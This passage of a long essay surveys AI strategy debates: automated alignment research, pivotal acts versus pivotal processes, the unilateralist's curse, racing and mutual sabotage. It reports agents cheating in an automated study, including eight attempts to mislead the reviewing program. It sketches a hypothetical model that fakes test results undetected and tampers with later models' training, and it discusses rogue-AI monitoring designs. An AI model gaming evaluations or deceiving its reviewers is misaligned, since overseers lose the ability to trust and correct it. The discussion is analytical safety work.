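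Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general ability had clearly declined. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules prevented them from copying behaviour from a stronger model or using test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from them.

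On all ten problems, the agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the problems. The participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

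The comparison was unequal, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a direct one. The people each submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. The scoring made this difference more important because it used a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve just one benchmark. An agent could notice the zero and fix its method, but a human participant could not. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. The study shows that agents can find good methods by running many inexpensive experiments, but not that they have better ideas than experienced researchers.

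A smaller experiment bears more directly on whether one generation of AI can help to secure the next. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten problems in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result is weak evidence about problems that the audit doesn't measure.

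The most serious limit on the evidence is that the agents need a benchmark to work towards, and nobody has one for the failures that worry Yudkowsky most, those that first appear in more powerful systems. Some of these failures may emerge only when an AI works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. In Carlsmith's model, this is how the frontier moves beyond the safety range.

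The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, an agent ran the same method again, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the eight reached the top three. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the reviewer was another copy of Opus 4.8.

Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagree about how to read this kind of evidence. One thinks that published results from automated safety research are already stronger than those from automated capabilities research, partly because safety experiments often need less computing power and agents can run more of them. Another replies that these studies aren't typical of the work needed to align a superintelligence. Developers can probably train AI to speed up its own development using tasks whose answers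 are easy to check, but much of the most important alignment work is hard to check. Chen and colleagues' study can't settle this disagreement because they deliberately chose problems with measurable answers.

### Attack and defence in computer security

Computer security allows a closer comparison, since attackers and defenders often work on the same flaw. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from the security fixes, which shows one way defence can help the attacker, because a fix reveals where the flaw was. If an attacker can exploit the flaw before users receive the fix, finding flaws faster doesn't protect those users unless the fixes also reach them faster.

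Defenders do have a head start. Open models lag behind closed ones at hacking, so software companies with access to the closed models can search for flaws before everyone has an equally good tool. This can help protect a browser that updates automatically, but it may not protect a hospital with old equipment, even if an AI found the flaw and wrote a perfect fix months ago. Epoch measured only one step of an attack on one program, so its result doesn't show which side AI helps more overall. But it does suggest that installing fixes will often be the slow part of defence, and that depends on people and institutions more than on AI.

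### What would decide between the two views

Progress in AI so far looks more like Christiano's picture than a sudden jump. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that developers already use AI heavily in AI research, yet their systems are still improving gradually. Christiano may have become less confident of a slow takeoff, though. According to a commenter under the post, he recently put the chance of one at only 40%. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

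Danger can also rise suddenly even when ability improves gradually. Another commenter under the post imagines a series of models that improve steadily. For several releases, the models seem harmless and the safety techniques work. Then a model that is only slightly better becomes able to fake its test results without its developers detecting it, and it tampers with the training of every later model. Gradual defence works only if tests become unreliable slowly enough for people to notice and replace them.

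The balance between attack and defence matters even if progress is slow. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example supports a pre-emptive act only if attack is easier than defence. If people could build microscopic defences that reliably destroyed microscopic weapons, they could wait for an attack and survive it, though they would still need AI they could trust. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests talking about an "AI defense system" instead of a pivotal act. This term leaves open what form the defence takes, but the author adds that the system would require aligned AI capable enough to serve in it.

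Alignment alone may not be enough if many people control powerful AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world where AGI reliably follows orders and has spread to many owners. Whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while their AGI improves itself and its weapons. Each owner therefore has a reason to strike before the others do, and one vicious owner could cause a disaster. The argument depends on the assumption that the first attacker would probably win, since an owner has little to gain from attacking rivals who would survive and respond.

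Suppose each owner independently has a 1% chance each year of releasing an AI that would destroy an undefended world. The chance of a year without a release is about 95% with five owners and about 37% with a hundred. If defenders can contain nine out of ten releases, the world with a hundred owners has about a 90% chance of surviving one year, but only about a 37% chance of surviving ten. Gradual defence could work for a long time in that world only if the defences kept improving or the owners became fewer or more careful.

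## The argument against any one group acting alone

The first owner could reduce the number of owners by shutting down the rest. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in April 2022 that an organisation planning to do this causes harm long before it has an AI capable of it. His post *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* is about the years when people are founding the organisation, hiring staff and dealing with outsiders. He found that most people who seriously proposed forcible pivotal acts had not thought about those years.

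### What the plan does to the people who hold it

An organisation planning a pivotal act has to hire people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Critch expects these people to distrust other institutions and to have trouble working with them in good faith. Those institutions will then stop wanting to help.

The staff will also come to distrust one another. As the team grows and people move to and from other companies, colleagues know each other less well, and it gets harder to say who "we" are in "us against the world". A new employee who disagrees with the plan may look like someone who could betray it. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes the chief executive's version of the problem, which is that a developer who would violate another company's property for the greater good might also walk out with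 the AGI on a thumb drive, because he has his own idea of the greater good.

If the team gets a powerful AI, Critch thinks its members will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence. The organisation has spent years hiring people who want to act, but they would need to be willing to wait, because the AI has to work the first time.

Rivals would probably learn of the plan from former employees. They would have reason to fear for their safety as well as their property, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure people. Critch expects frightened rivals to race harder and take more risks, which would shrink the lead the plan depends on. Governments that threaten one another's AI projects face a similar problem.

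These are all predictions, and Critch doesn't give an example of a company that tried. One reader replied that AI companies already have so many reasons to race that one more would change little. That is a fair answer to the point about rivals, but it doesn't address the predicted damage to the organisation's own judgement.

Another reader, under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, thought that the organisation's attitude would hardly matter. Once it had an aligned AGI, it would ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI would dissuade it from a unilateral act if that were a mistake. Rivals could foresee this, so they would have no extra reason to panic. But this argument assumes that the AGI would give trustworthy advice about world politics, and people who favour a task AI expect such a wise adviser to be harder to align. The advice would also come too late to prevent most of the harm Critch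 describes, which happens before anyone has an AGI.

### The gap in the argument for force

*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* sets out the usual argument for shutting down rivals in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully.
2. If the first group builds a safe AGI but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
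3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first step, and would accept the second if "the group allows" were changed to "the world allows". The conclusion then no longer follows. Somebody has to stop the dangerous projects, but it needn't be the company with the AGI, and whoever does it needn't use the AGI.

Critch suggests that the company persuade others instead. Before it reaches AGI, it will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. Critch doesn't want technology companies to leave regulation entirely to governments, but he objects to one company doing all the work and making all the judgement calls at the last minute.

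A commenter on the post denied that anyone was committing a fallacy. The commenter wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, where they worry about extinction and most organisations don't. Telling them that this is the United Nations' job is no use, the commenter argued, if they can't make the United Nations care, because "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter seems right about the logic, since the argument for pivotal acts becomes valid once it includes the premise that nobody else will stop the dangerous projects. Most of the argument's supporters believe that premise, but Critch and his critics disagree about whether it is true.

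Neither possibility undermines his view that humanity should be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, but that AGI companies shouldn't plan to do it. His emergencies include an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and an irresponsible country that is building one unsafely. He suggests using a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics, because it has fewer side effects than explosives or mass propaganda. The same device threatens competitors if a company controls it, with all the effects on trust and racing described above. And if an AGI carries out the attack, or even recommends it, people also have to worry that the AGI is deceiving them.

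### A change brought about in pieces

In June 2022, Critch explained that he still thinks humanity has to make a large change of course, but he objects to getting the whole change from one person, institution or AI.

He gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A network of pulse emitters can also shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them, and various states installed them in their own territory, though the finished network might be identical.

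Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no pivotal weak acts, and he takes this as a reason not to ask any single AI or group to do the whole job. A process can change the world piece by piece. It doesn't constantly alarm people about a group that means to change everything by itself, and it doesn't need a laboratory full of developers who think like "villains", a term he takes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Critch doesn't promise that humanity will manage the coordination, and he leaves open whether the immune system would be enough to make the world safe.

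Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds mild only because it is vague. He said somebody would have to run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused monitoring, and whether drones would kill the leaders who resisted. He also asked how anyone could be sure that the "world dictatorship" in charge would stay friendly to its citizens. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are.

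An engineer in the same discussion described how the monitoring might work. Many computers would inspect internet traffic. Each could send only short alerts in a fixed format to a central machine cut off from the wider network, and a person would review every alert before anything fired. A hostile AI that took over one of the inspecting computers could do little more than send a false alert or withhold a real one. The engineer still doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes anything a computer could look for, and suspected that a pulse emitter would in practice be a missile with a small explosion. If so, a false alarm about a computer in China or Russia could mean firing a missile into that country.

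Another participant argued that a crude detector would either shut down ordinary computers or miss a rogue AI that behaves discreetly. A precise detector would need constant updates as AI changes, and a hostile AI could attack the people who write the updates.

Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work among many institutions doesn't make the finished system less destructive, because the emitters destroy the same equipment whoever installed them. But sharing the work does change who has agreed to the system and how many people get a chance to find the fault in the detector before anyone connects it to a weapon.

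#### Why some people want to keep single acts in view

The commenter Rob B. welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts unmentionable. Suppose, he argued, there is a 10% chance that humanity will need one. If people have spent years treating the subject as villainous, they will have no careful plan when they need it and may rush into a bad one. He also worried that flaws are harder to spot in a plan with many steps and actors, and that committees would slow the most careful projects more than the careless ones.

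He distinguished between a policy that is "safer" because it is less likely to cause a disaster and one that is "safer" because a disaster is less likely to follow it. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that tests could do, but the lack of testing led to much more harm. Similarly, an AI project that renounces pivotal acts may become less dangerous itself but still leave the world in more danger.

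His preferred act, described under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is less destructive than burning chips. Like Yudkowsky's example, it begins with uploading, but thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers would then monitor the world's AGI projects. They could step in locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a large scale. Yudkowsky's questions still apply to this act as much as to the immune system. Somebody has to choose the thinkers and control what they do to a project whose owners refuse to stop.

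Rob B. estimated that if humanity saves itself, the chance that it does so through a pivotal process is about 2–5%. His opponent gave almost the same odds to deliberately planned pivotal acts, and traced this wide disagreement to different beliefs about whether AI progress will come in sudden jumps and how likely disaster is if nobody does anything drastic. A better account of the harms Critch describes probably wouldn't bring the two sides together, because neither of these beliefs is about how organisations behave.

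### Whether governments are the easier route

Wentworth criticized the part of Critch's case that relies on persuading outsiders. He wrote that the world still hasn't banned gain-of-function research, despite having plenty of ideas for regulating it and seeing frightening demonstrations of it. He considers AI much harder to ban because its central problems, unlike a plague, are hard to notice, and because it has a giant economic incentive behind it that gain-of-function research lacks.

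One reply was that the two cases could differ in a helpful way, because a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten states directly. States are more willing to defend themselves than to protect the public from a remote danger.

Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act without the intentions that lead up to it. He argued that a project capable of such an act would frighten other laboratories and institutions long before it was ready. Wentworth accepted that this was a drawback, but objected that Critch had listed the problems of one option without comparing it with the other. He thought aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for how rivals would react. Wentworth is right that a list of problems isn't a comparison, but he gave no basis for his own estimate.

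Critch conceded more to Yudkowsky, who had been equally scornful about governments. He said he might bet the same way if he were looking from outside the universe, but he didn't think it productive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate. His case therefore doesn't require much confidence in governments. Wentworth later wrote that he should lose some credit for his original comment because the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI research, though he still didn't expect a ban.

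A group that acts alone may still have to deal with governments. One reader asked what the team would do the day after it melted the chips. Every government would regard it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their factories in a more hostile mood. To survive, the team would need at least an AI that could defeat every army. To keep society from collapsing, it would probably also have to replace, take over or persuade existing governments. The reader thought an AI that could do all this safely would not be much easier to build than a fully aligned one. If this is right, the team would still face the political problem it hoped to escape, and governments would by then be hostile to it.

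A commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who ruled the world would need no AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this, and added that technical ability mostly helps people who want to act alone, while political ability helps people respect others' consent.

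Wentworth openly defended acting without consent. A critic had compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people support a ban on gain-of-function research. Wentworth instead imagined a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. He thought people should obviously release it if it worked as advertised, because official approval would take at least a decade and viruses would kill a great many people in the meantime.

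The difficulty is that the virus might not work as advertised. The people holding it would have only their own estimate of what it does, and other laboratories might have such a virus too.

### The unilateralist's curse

Another commenter on Critch's first post thought that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but that a good person who happened to end up with the necessary AI should take the opportunity. The danger of acting with a misaligned AI seemed to the commenter to be a matter for ordinary cost-benefit calculation, and they asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in making it.

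Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how several groups can together take too many risks even when each is unbiased and wants only the common good. They imagine twenty technologically advanced countries, any of which could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one decides that the benefits are greater and cools the planet for everybody. Whether the planet is cooled therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too high.

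The mathematics is short. Suppose that an act would do more harm than good, and that each group has a probability *p* of mistakenly judging it worthwhile. A group holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If *N* groups make independent mistakes, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 5% and ten groups, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The table shows how quickly the chance grows.

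| Groups able to act | Each errs with 5% probability | Each errs with 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

Ten groups would together pose about the same risk as a single group with a 5% error rate only if each of the ten had an error rate near 0.5%. If each has a 5% error rate and one drops out, the chance that at least one group errs falls only from 40% to 37%. A company that pauses alone has much the same problem.

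Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from how bad the act is. Each group's estimate equals the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single group mistakes the act for a beneficial one about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about half. Very harmful acts are less likely to be taken, because only a very large error would make them look good. The curse is worst for acts that are moderately harmful, or whose effects are so hard to estimate that large errors are common. The effects of a pivotal act seem clearly to be that hard to estimate.

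Their historical examples show how the mistakes happen. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did it in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The case of Joseph Rotblat is closer to the reasoning behind pivotal acts, because he acted alone out of fear that somebody worse would get there first. In 1939, this Polish physicist realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that he chose wrongly. But he later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he had come to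 think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

### How a group could correct for it

The simplest remedy is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may end the disagreement, but it is slow, the groups may not know who the others are, and in some cases sharing the information is dangerous. For example, a company that explains in detail why its AI could disable every rival would alert those rivals to the threat and show them what to build.

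A group can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if all the others have decided not to act, so it should judge the act as if everyone else had considered it and declined. Careful bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because they know the winner is usually the person who most overestimated it.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in a simple case, where good and bad acts are equally common and the groups' errors are typically as large as the differences in value. A single group should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least one standard deviation. If an act's true value is one standard deviation below zero, this stricter rule lowers the chance that any of four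 groups wrongly acts from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is one standard deviation above zero, at least one of the four still acts about 94% of the time.

Few people can do such calculations for a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose that groups defer in what they do while keeping their own beliefs. Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting only the tallest person decide, because it replaces many judgements with one. More sensibly, groups can follow existing law or hold a vote among everyone able to act. If each of five groups independently errs 5% of the time, a majority will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time, compared with a 23% chance that at least one acts by mistake when each decides alone. If they can't hold a vote, each can try to imagine how it would go.

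Biologists have made decisions about risky research collectively. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

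Deciding who should vote on a pivotal act is hard. A vote among the companies able to carry one out would exclude nearly everyone it affects. It would also exclude those who never tried to build AGI because they thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this skews the result, because the people able to carry out the act are disproportionately those who thought that ability worth having.

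Some people accept that a group might be unable to get anyone's agreement in time. One forum writer proposed that such a group bind itself with public promises, mainly never to make anyone regret having supported the project or not having opposed it. The group would also promise to obey international law unless it had to break it to prevent a catastrophe comparable to or worse than nuclear war. These promises would ease some of the fear Critch describes if rivals believed them. But a critic pointed out that any group convinced the world is about to end could use the exception to obeying the law, and that the most easily convinced group would use it first.

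### Where the model stops applying

The 40% figure depends on the ten groups making mistakes independently, but AI companies' mistakes are probably correlated. Their staff read the same papers, move between the same employers and may rely on similar AI systems for advice. If all ten groups always made the same mistake, the chance that at least one would act would be 5%, the same as for a single group.

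When groups tend to make the same mistakes, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but voting also does less to correct it. Suppose that each of ten groups wrongly decides to act 5% of the time. In 4% of cases they all do so because they share a false assumption, and the rest of their errors are independent. The chance that at least one group wrongly acts is then about 14%. Requiring a majority vote reduces this only to about 4%, because the vote can't correct the shared assumption. Consulting people outside the industry, who may not share it, would help more than adding another laboratory to the vote.

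The model also doesn't establish whether a pivotal act would be harmful. If the act is better than doing nothing, having more groups able to do it is an advantage, since one will probably go ahead even if the others are too timid. Yudkowsky believes that doing nothing leads to extinction, so he credits the act with an enormous benefit before weighing its side effects. The curse is compatible with his view, but it gives a group that shares it a reason to lower its estimate of the act's value if other capable, well-informed groups have considered the act and refused.

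In his scenario, only one group may have AGI at first. The formula then gives just *p*, with no apparent curse, but this group's *p* may be well above that of a group picked at random. It reached AGI first partly because others slowed down or gave up, perhaps from caution, so its members are likely to be more optimistic than average about controlling AI.

Some history counts against the argument. In their 2016 paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear whether a general rule against acting alone would have improved the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this point. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, revealed how hopeless the American war in Vietnam was by leaking the Pentagon Papers, although most people with access to them presumably thought he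 shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards independence did them good.

The historical record of dissidents is a poor guide to pivotal acts. A society can survive many mistaken dissidents and still benefit from the few who were right, but this no longer holds when a single mistake could be permanent. The record also can't include a mistake that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

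The same mathematics applies to cooperation. If a good act needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic party can block it. If ten states must all join a worthwhile scheme and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the scheme fails about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They suspect that some vetoes reflect honest misjudgements of the common good as well as national interests.

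This is a serious problem for a pivotal process that depends on every major power. Critch's immune system protects everyone poorly if one large country stays outside it and an AI can run there undisturbed. The participants could act by majority vote so that a single mistaken refusal wouldn't stop them. They would then have to decide what to do about the country that refused, which was Yudkowsky's question about the emitters.

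## States that would stop rivals by superiority or by sabotage

A country that refuses to join a common scheme is less of an obstacle to a state strong enough to overrule it. Some writers on AI strategy therefore look to powerful governments and have suggested two ways they could stop dangerous projects abroad. A state or an alliance could get so far ahead in AI that its rivals have to accept its terms. Or several states could each threaten to sabotage any project that might give one of them such a lead.

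### Winning first and offering terms afterwards

The first plan depends on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state to build superintelligence will have one. They quote at length from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. His plan for the United States runs as follows:

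1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research. Progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months could be decisive.
2. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons. Aschenbrenner mentions superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, so that rivals can no longer rely on nuclear weapons for protection.
3. When it becomes clear that the United States will win, it offers China and other adversaries a deal. They accept a ban on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States promises not to interfere in their affairs and shares the peaceful benefits.

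Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar hope in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted democracies to become strong enough that autocracies couldn't undermine or conquer them, and thought democracies might turn their superiority in AI into a lasting advantage. He called the optimistic outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amadori and colleagues point out that such plans rely on diplomatic pressure and don't require the winners to attack anyone. Supporters of these plans don't confidently predict that the democracies will win, which is why they present the race as one the democracies have to enter.

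This resembles the forcible pivotal act that Critch criticised, except that a government would carry it out instead of a company. A government has a better claim to make such demands, but the rivals it has to stop may have nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer once everyone can see who will win, but that is also when the losing side has the most reason to attack. He knows this and hopes the deal will prevent last-ditch sabotage. However, a rival that sees defeat coming could attack before the offer is made. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into agreement or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

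### Why a lead might not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether being first would bring a decisive advantage. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. People who want to race seem to expect that at some level, AI can overpower anyone one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader may need a far larger lead, such as level 30 against level 15.

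A lead that large would be hard to gain because rivals can steal the leader's model. Specialists rate the security of AI projects on a five-level scale, and a project at level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three and thought they were very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. A country with a stolen model can catch up at once if its engineers are skilled enough to run and improve it.

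The leader would also have to turn software into military power. It would need factories to build drones and interceptors, and robotics has progressed more slowly than AI software. Any defence against nuclear retaliation would have to meet a very high standard. If a rival fires 600 warheads and a shield stops 99% of them, six still arrive. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear state. Nobody can test this claim, and Rendall and colleagues compare speculation about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

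An extremely rapid improvement in AI might still give one state a decisive lead. But that state would have very little time to check each new system before using it to build the next, so it would be more likely to lose control of its AI and, with it, the advantage. Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of its time for extra alignment work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that American leaders would do so, noting that the Trump administration has announced it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment. They also warn that an American monopoly could help someone become a dictator at home.

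### Whether racing pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a bad choice even for a state that cares only about itself. They first treat the decision as a prisoner's dilemma, as supporters of racing do, and then change two of the payoffs. The table shows one state's payoffs.

| View | The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
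| Supporters of racing | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Race | 3 | 1 |

In the supporters' version, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a two-sided race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely for everyone, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

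This conclusion depends on a further claim, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Even with the new numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so the table alone gives a state no reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, but taking them literally shows how much holding back would have to change the rival's behavior. If a rival is 90% likely to race against a state that races, holding back is the better choice only if it lowers that probability below 60%.

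Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect that one state's choice has some effect on whether its rivals race. A state that races signals to its rivals that they need to race too, and in 2025 the rivals didn't seem to have started. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many of the leading models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention, but set aside, the possibility that a race to extinction is worse than a rival's victory. If it is, the payoff for a two-sided race falls below 0, and holding back is never the worse choice. The table therefore illustrates a judgement about how dangerous AI is, but that judgement has to be reached by other means.

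### Threatening to sabotage any bid

The second plan tries to stop anyone from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They accept much of the dominance doctrine, and compare the only nation with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that announced the paper, companies can't end the race by pausing voluntarily, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance.

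A state may fear a rival's AI project because the rival might succeed and dominate it, or might lose control of the AI. Either way, the state would rather stop the project than let it finish. It can begin with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every major power knows that the others will do this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence. A state doesn't need a decisive advantage or a superhuman AI for this threat to work.

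The comparison with nuclear weapons is less close than the name suggests. A nuclear state's threat to retaliate deters an attack even if the retaliation would come a day later, but a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. It therefore has to act on an estimate of the rival's progress, and a cautious government will want to act early.

Such estimates could easily be wrong. Rendall and colleagues observe that states can count missiles and planes with satellites, but nobody can count AI that way, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this might lead to war. In their scenario, a state knows that its rival has started to hide its AI work, wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most advanced system yet, and considers firing missiles at it.

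A state could more easily avoid that choice if milder forms of sabotage were reliable, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that they will stay reliable. Even in wars between states with strong hackers, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. A well-funded AI project could also use many AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws. If the project became very hard to infiltrate or hack, the threat would depend entirely on missiles.

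MAIM also requires the leaders of every important state to think that superintelligence is either extremely dangerous or a route to dominance, and to expect their rivals to act on the same belief. A government that considers this science fiction may build the forbidden system without realising that it has provoked anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on the Cuban missile crisis to warn that there is always someone who doesn't get the message.

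Even a stable system of threats would probably be temporary. As training requires less computing power and can be spread over many places, a state may no longer need a large data centre that others can find and bomb. In the meantime, each state will want AI that can outwit and police its rivals, and training for that purpose could make systems more inclined to seek power.

Other critics have examined deterrence in more detail. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI tried to identify the changes the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued against the plan in a 2025 post, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

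Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence altogether, because it could give researchers more time to work on alignment and a race might be just as likely to end in nuclear war. They say they can't determine whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous. They would take sabotage most seriously if there were good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close.

### Whether a state would really attack

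The two plans depend on opposite reactions from a government whose rival is about to win. The leading state in Aschenbrenner's plan needs its rivals to stay calm until it can offer them terms, whereas MAIM works only if rivals are ready to attack. Evidence that nuclear powers won't start a preventive war over AI therefore makes racing look safer and deterrence look weaker.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack, as well as Wildeford and Delaney. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so politicians may not take it seriously enough to fight over it. An attack might also fail to end the rival's programme.

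Nuclear history also offers some evidence that a state might attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes this more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. But American planes had photographed the Soviet missiles in Cuba, while a government that attacked over AI would be acting on a forecast, so the crisis doesn't show how it would behave.

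Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model the decision. Suppose that a preventive war would cost a rival *c*, and that the leader would cost it a larger amount, *V*, by overrunning it. If the probability that the leader will do this is *p*, the rival does better to attack only when

*p* > *c* / *V*.

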